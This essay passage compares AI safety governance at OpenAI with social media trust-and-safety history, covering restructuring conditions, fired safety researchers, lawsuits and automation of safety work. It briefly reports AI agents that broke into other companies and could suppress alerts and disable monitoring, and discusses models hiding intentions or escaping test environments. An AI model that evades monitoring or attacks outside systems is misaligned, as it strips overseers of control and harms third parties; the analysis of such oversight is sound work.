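OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, reorganized its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. Those conditions are the closest parallel in AI to Facebook's FTC order.

The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair must be someone who isn't on the company's board within a year,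 and Delaware must get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

On paper, these conditions are stronger than anything a trust-and-safety team had. Meta's privacy committee must approve the removal of a compliance officer, but OpenAI's committee can block a product. A critic named Weissman told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The conditions also protect the committee but not the researchers who would have to tell it that a model was unsafe.

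Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of those researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which investigated the attack from outside. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he did so, without giving details or putting anything in writing.

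Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. We can't tell who is right about the motive. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't publish, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version.

On 8 October the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four evaluators. Mother Jones notes that the work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The committee and the outside evaluations have outlasted some of their supporters at OpenAI. That fits the prediction, but three dismissals are too few to establish a pattern.

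California's new law also protects safety employees at large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It probably wouldn't cover a researcher who shared too much with an outside nonprofit. Former Facebook staff complained to the SEC because they faced a similar gap in the law.

### Washington's changing demands

Within a year, the Trump administration has pushed AI developers both to loosen their safety restrictions and to accept more safety oversight. Around February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow its technology in autonomous weapons, and a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, according to Voss. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to outside assessments of their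 safety controls, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows officials trying to punish a company for being too cautious. It is not quite the same as the House subpoenas over content moderation, because the Pentagon was objecting to a limit on how a customer could use a model. The events also came in a different order. Social media companies faced demands for more moderation first and attacks on it later, while Anthropic was blacklisted months before the accord.

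Whether the pressure reverses again may depend on the subject. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, and California's, a Democrat, are both suing OpenAI. Harm to children united the parties against Instagram for years, and rogue AI agents that break into other companies could unite them too. Political bias is more likely to divide them. In early 2024 Google's Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and critics accused the company of bias against conservatives. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares this with Republicans' earlier accusations against Facebook and Twitter. If the comparison holds, staff who decide how a chatbot answers political questions will be more exposed to political pressure than staff who test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

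### Will automation justify the next cut?

AI already does part of the safety work. METR's investigators, working with a researcher from another nonprofit, had six days on site at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to their report, as quoted by Mother Jones. They warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Without the agents, they might not have got through the records, but people still had to catch the agents' mistakes.

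Kelley and colleagues heard similar hopes from the 43 trust-and-safety experts in their workshops. The experts expected AI to help detect harmful content at scale and conduct investigations, but they expected attackers to benefit first. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI, though they also report the experts' concerns.

The prediction has no direct support yet, because no AI developer in these examples has given automation as its reason for cutting safety staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI described its changes to the Preparedness team as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

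Automation is also riskier at AI developers than it was at Facebook. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's early-October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A spam filter that misses spam can't switch off the system that checks its work, so AI developers have a better reason than Meta had to keep people in charge of the checks. That may not stop them from cutting staff, since TikTok went ahead with its cuts while employees were still pointing out the software's mistakes.

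### How AI developers differ from social media companies

Appel finds that both industries moderate content, hide how their software makes decisions, and grew rapidly while regulation lagged. She argues that most of the differences that matter for regulation are "differences in degree, and not differences in kind", and that self-regulation of social media "did not always work". She recommends that AI companies invest in trust and safety, where their teams were much smaller than those at social media companies. Appel has worked on two research projects with Meta. Her 2024 paper is about content and predates agents breaking into other companies, so it barely covers the largest difference between the industries.

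#### Responsibility for the model's own conduct

Section 230 protected Facebook from liability for what its users posted, but OpenAI can't blame a user for the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

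The state's law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each incident once, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, a trivial amount, although courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. The court orders Bonta wants matter more, because they would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he wins, some of OpenAI's monitoring work could gain the kind of legal backing that Facebook's privacy reviews have.

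This difference should make safety work at AI developers last longer, but it could also make companies more secretive. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. Such warnings can become evidence against a company that ignored them, and that risk may also have led Meta to restrict its research on harm.

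#### Safety research that improves the product

AI developers have a commercial reason to keep some safety research, because customers will pay for agents that follow instructions reliably. Removing a hateful post from Facebook, by contrast, doesn't make its ads work better. The commercial value of some safety research may be one reason OpenAI merged safety with research.

We should expect work on making models obedient to survive cuts better than work on deciding whether to release them. A researcher who shows that a new model can hide its intentions may delay its launch by a month, and the company earns nothing from the delay.

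#### Scarce staff

Safety researchers can put more pressure on their employers by resigning than a content moderator in Barcelona could. Few people can do advanced safety research, and those who can have other offers. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February when safety researchers at both companies publicly quit. KJZZ reports that after the Hugging Face attack, another Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology that caught lawmakers' attention.

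Scarcity gives these researchers more bargaining power, which should discourage cuts, though the October dismissals show that scarce skills don't guarantee anyone's job. Scarcity also means that a company can lose a team to resignations in a few weeks and can't easily rebuild it.

#### No large contract workforce

Outsourcing firms let Facebook double its content reviewers within months. AI developers have no comparable pool of contractors who can do safety research, so after a scandal they will probably add fewer safety staff, and more slowly. That may be why OpenAI borrowed six people from Apollo instead of announcing plans to add thousands.

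When cuts come, they will also fall directly on specialists. Twitter could dismiss most of its safety engineers and still have moderators to answer complaints. An AI developer that lost as large a share of its safety researchers might have nobody left to run safety tests.

Outsiders could take a long time to notice cuts to AI safety work. Appel points out that chatbots usually moderate their answers before anyone sees them, whereas Facebook users can often see what the company has removed or left up. Testing before a launch is even less visible. If a developer stopped checking whether its agents could escape a test environment, the public might not find out until an agent escaped.

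### Comparison with industrial disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with disasters in other fields, including the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. It argues that people inside these organizations often knew about the danger beforehand, but that social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on it. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new flight-control system. The company told regulators that the system had performed well in a military tanker, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

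By this comparison, the size of a safety team matters less than whether its warnings reach someone who can stop the project. Judged this way, the changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team look more worrying than they would from headcount alone. At NASA, different teams and contractors each knew part of the problem with Challenger. Similarly, if one person at OpenAI studies biological risk and another studies cyber risk, each may miss a danger that involves both. OpenAI's answer is that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, who could combine their findings.

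Kroll and colleagues also doubt that research to improve a product makes it safe. They say people mistake better functionality for safety in many current methods, such as training a model to behave as its developer wants. An agent that follows instructions more reliably can still do damage if its test environment has a hole in it. They recommend senior jobs dedicated to safety and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. OpenAI has a senior safety job, but it has merged safety with research, so the person who objects to a launch may answer to an executive who wants it to go ahead.
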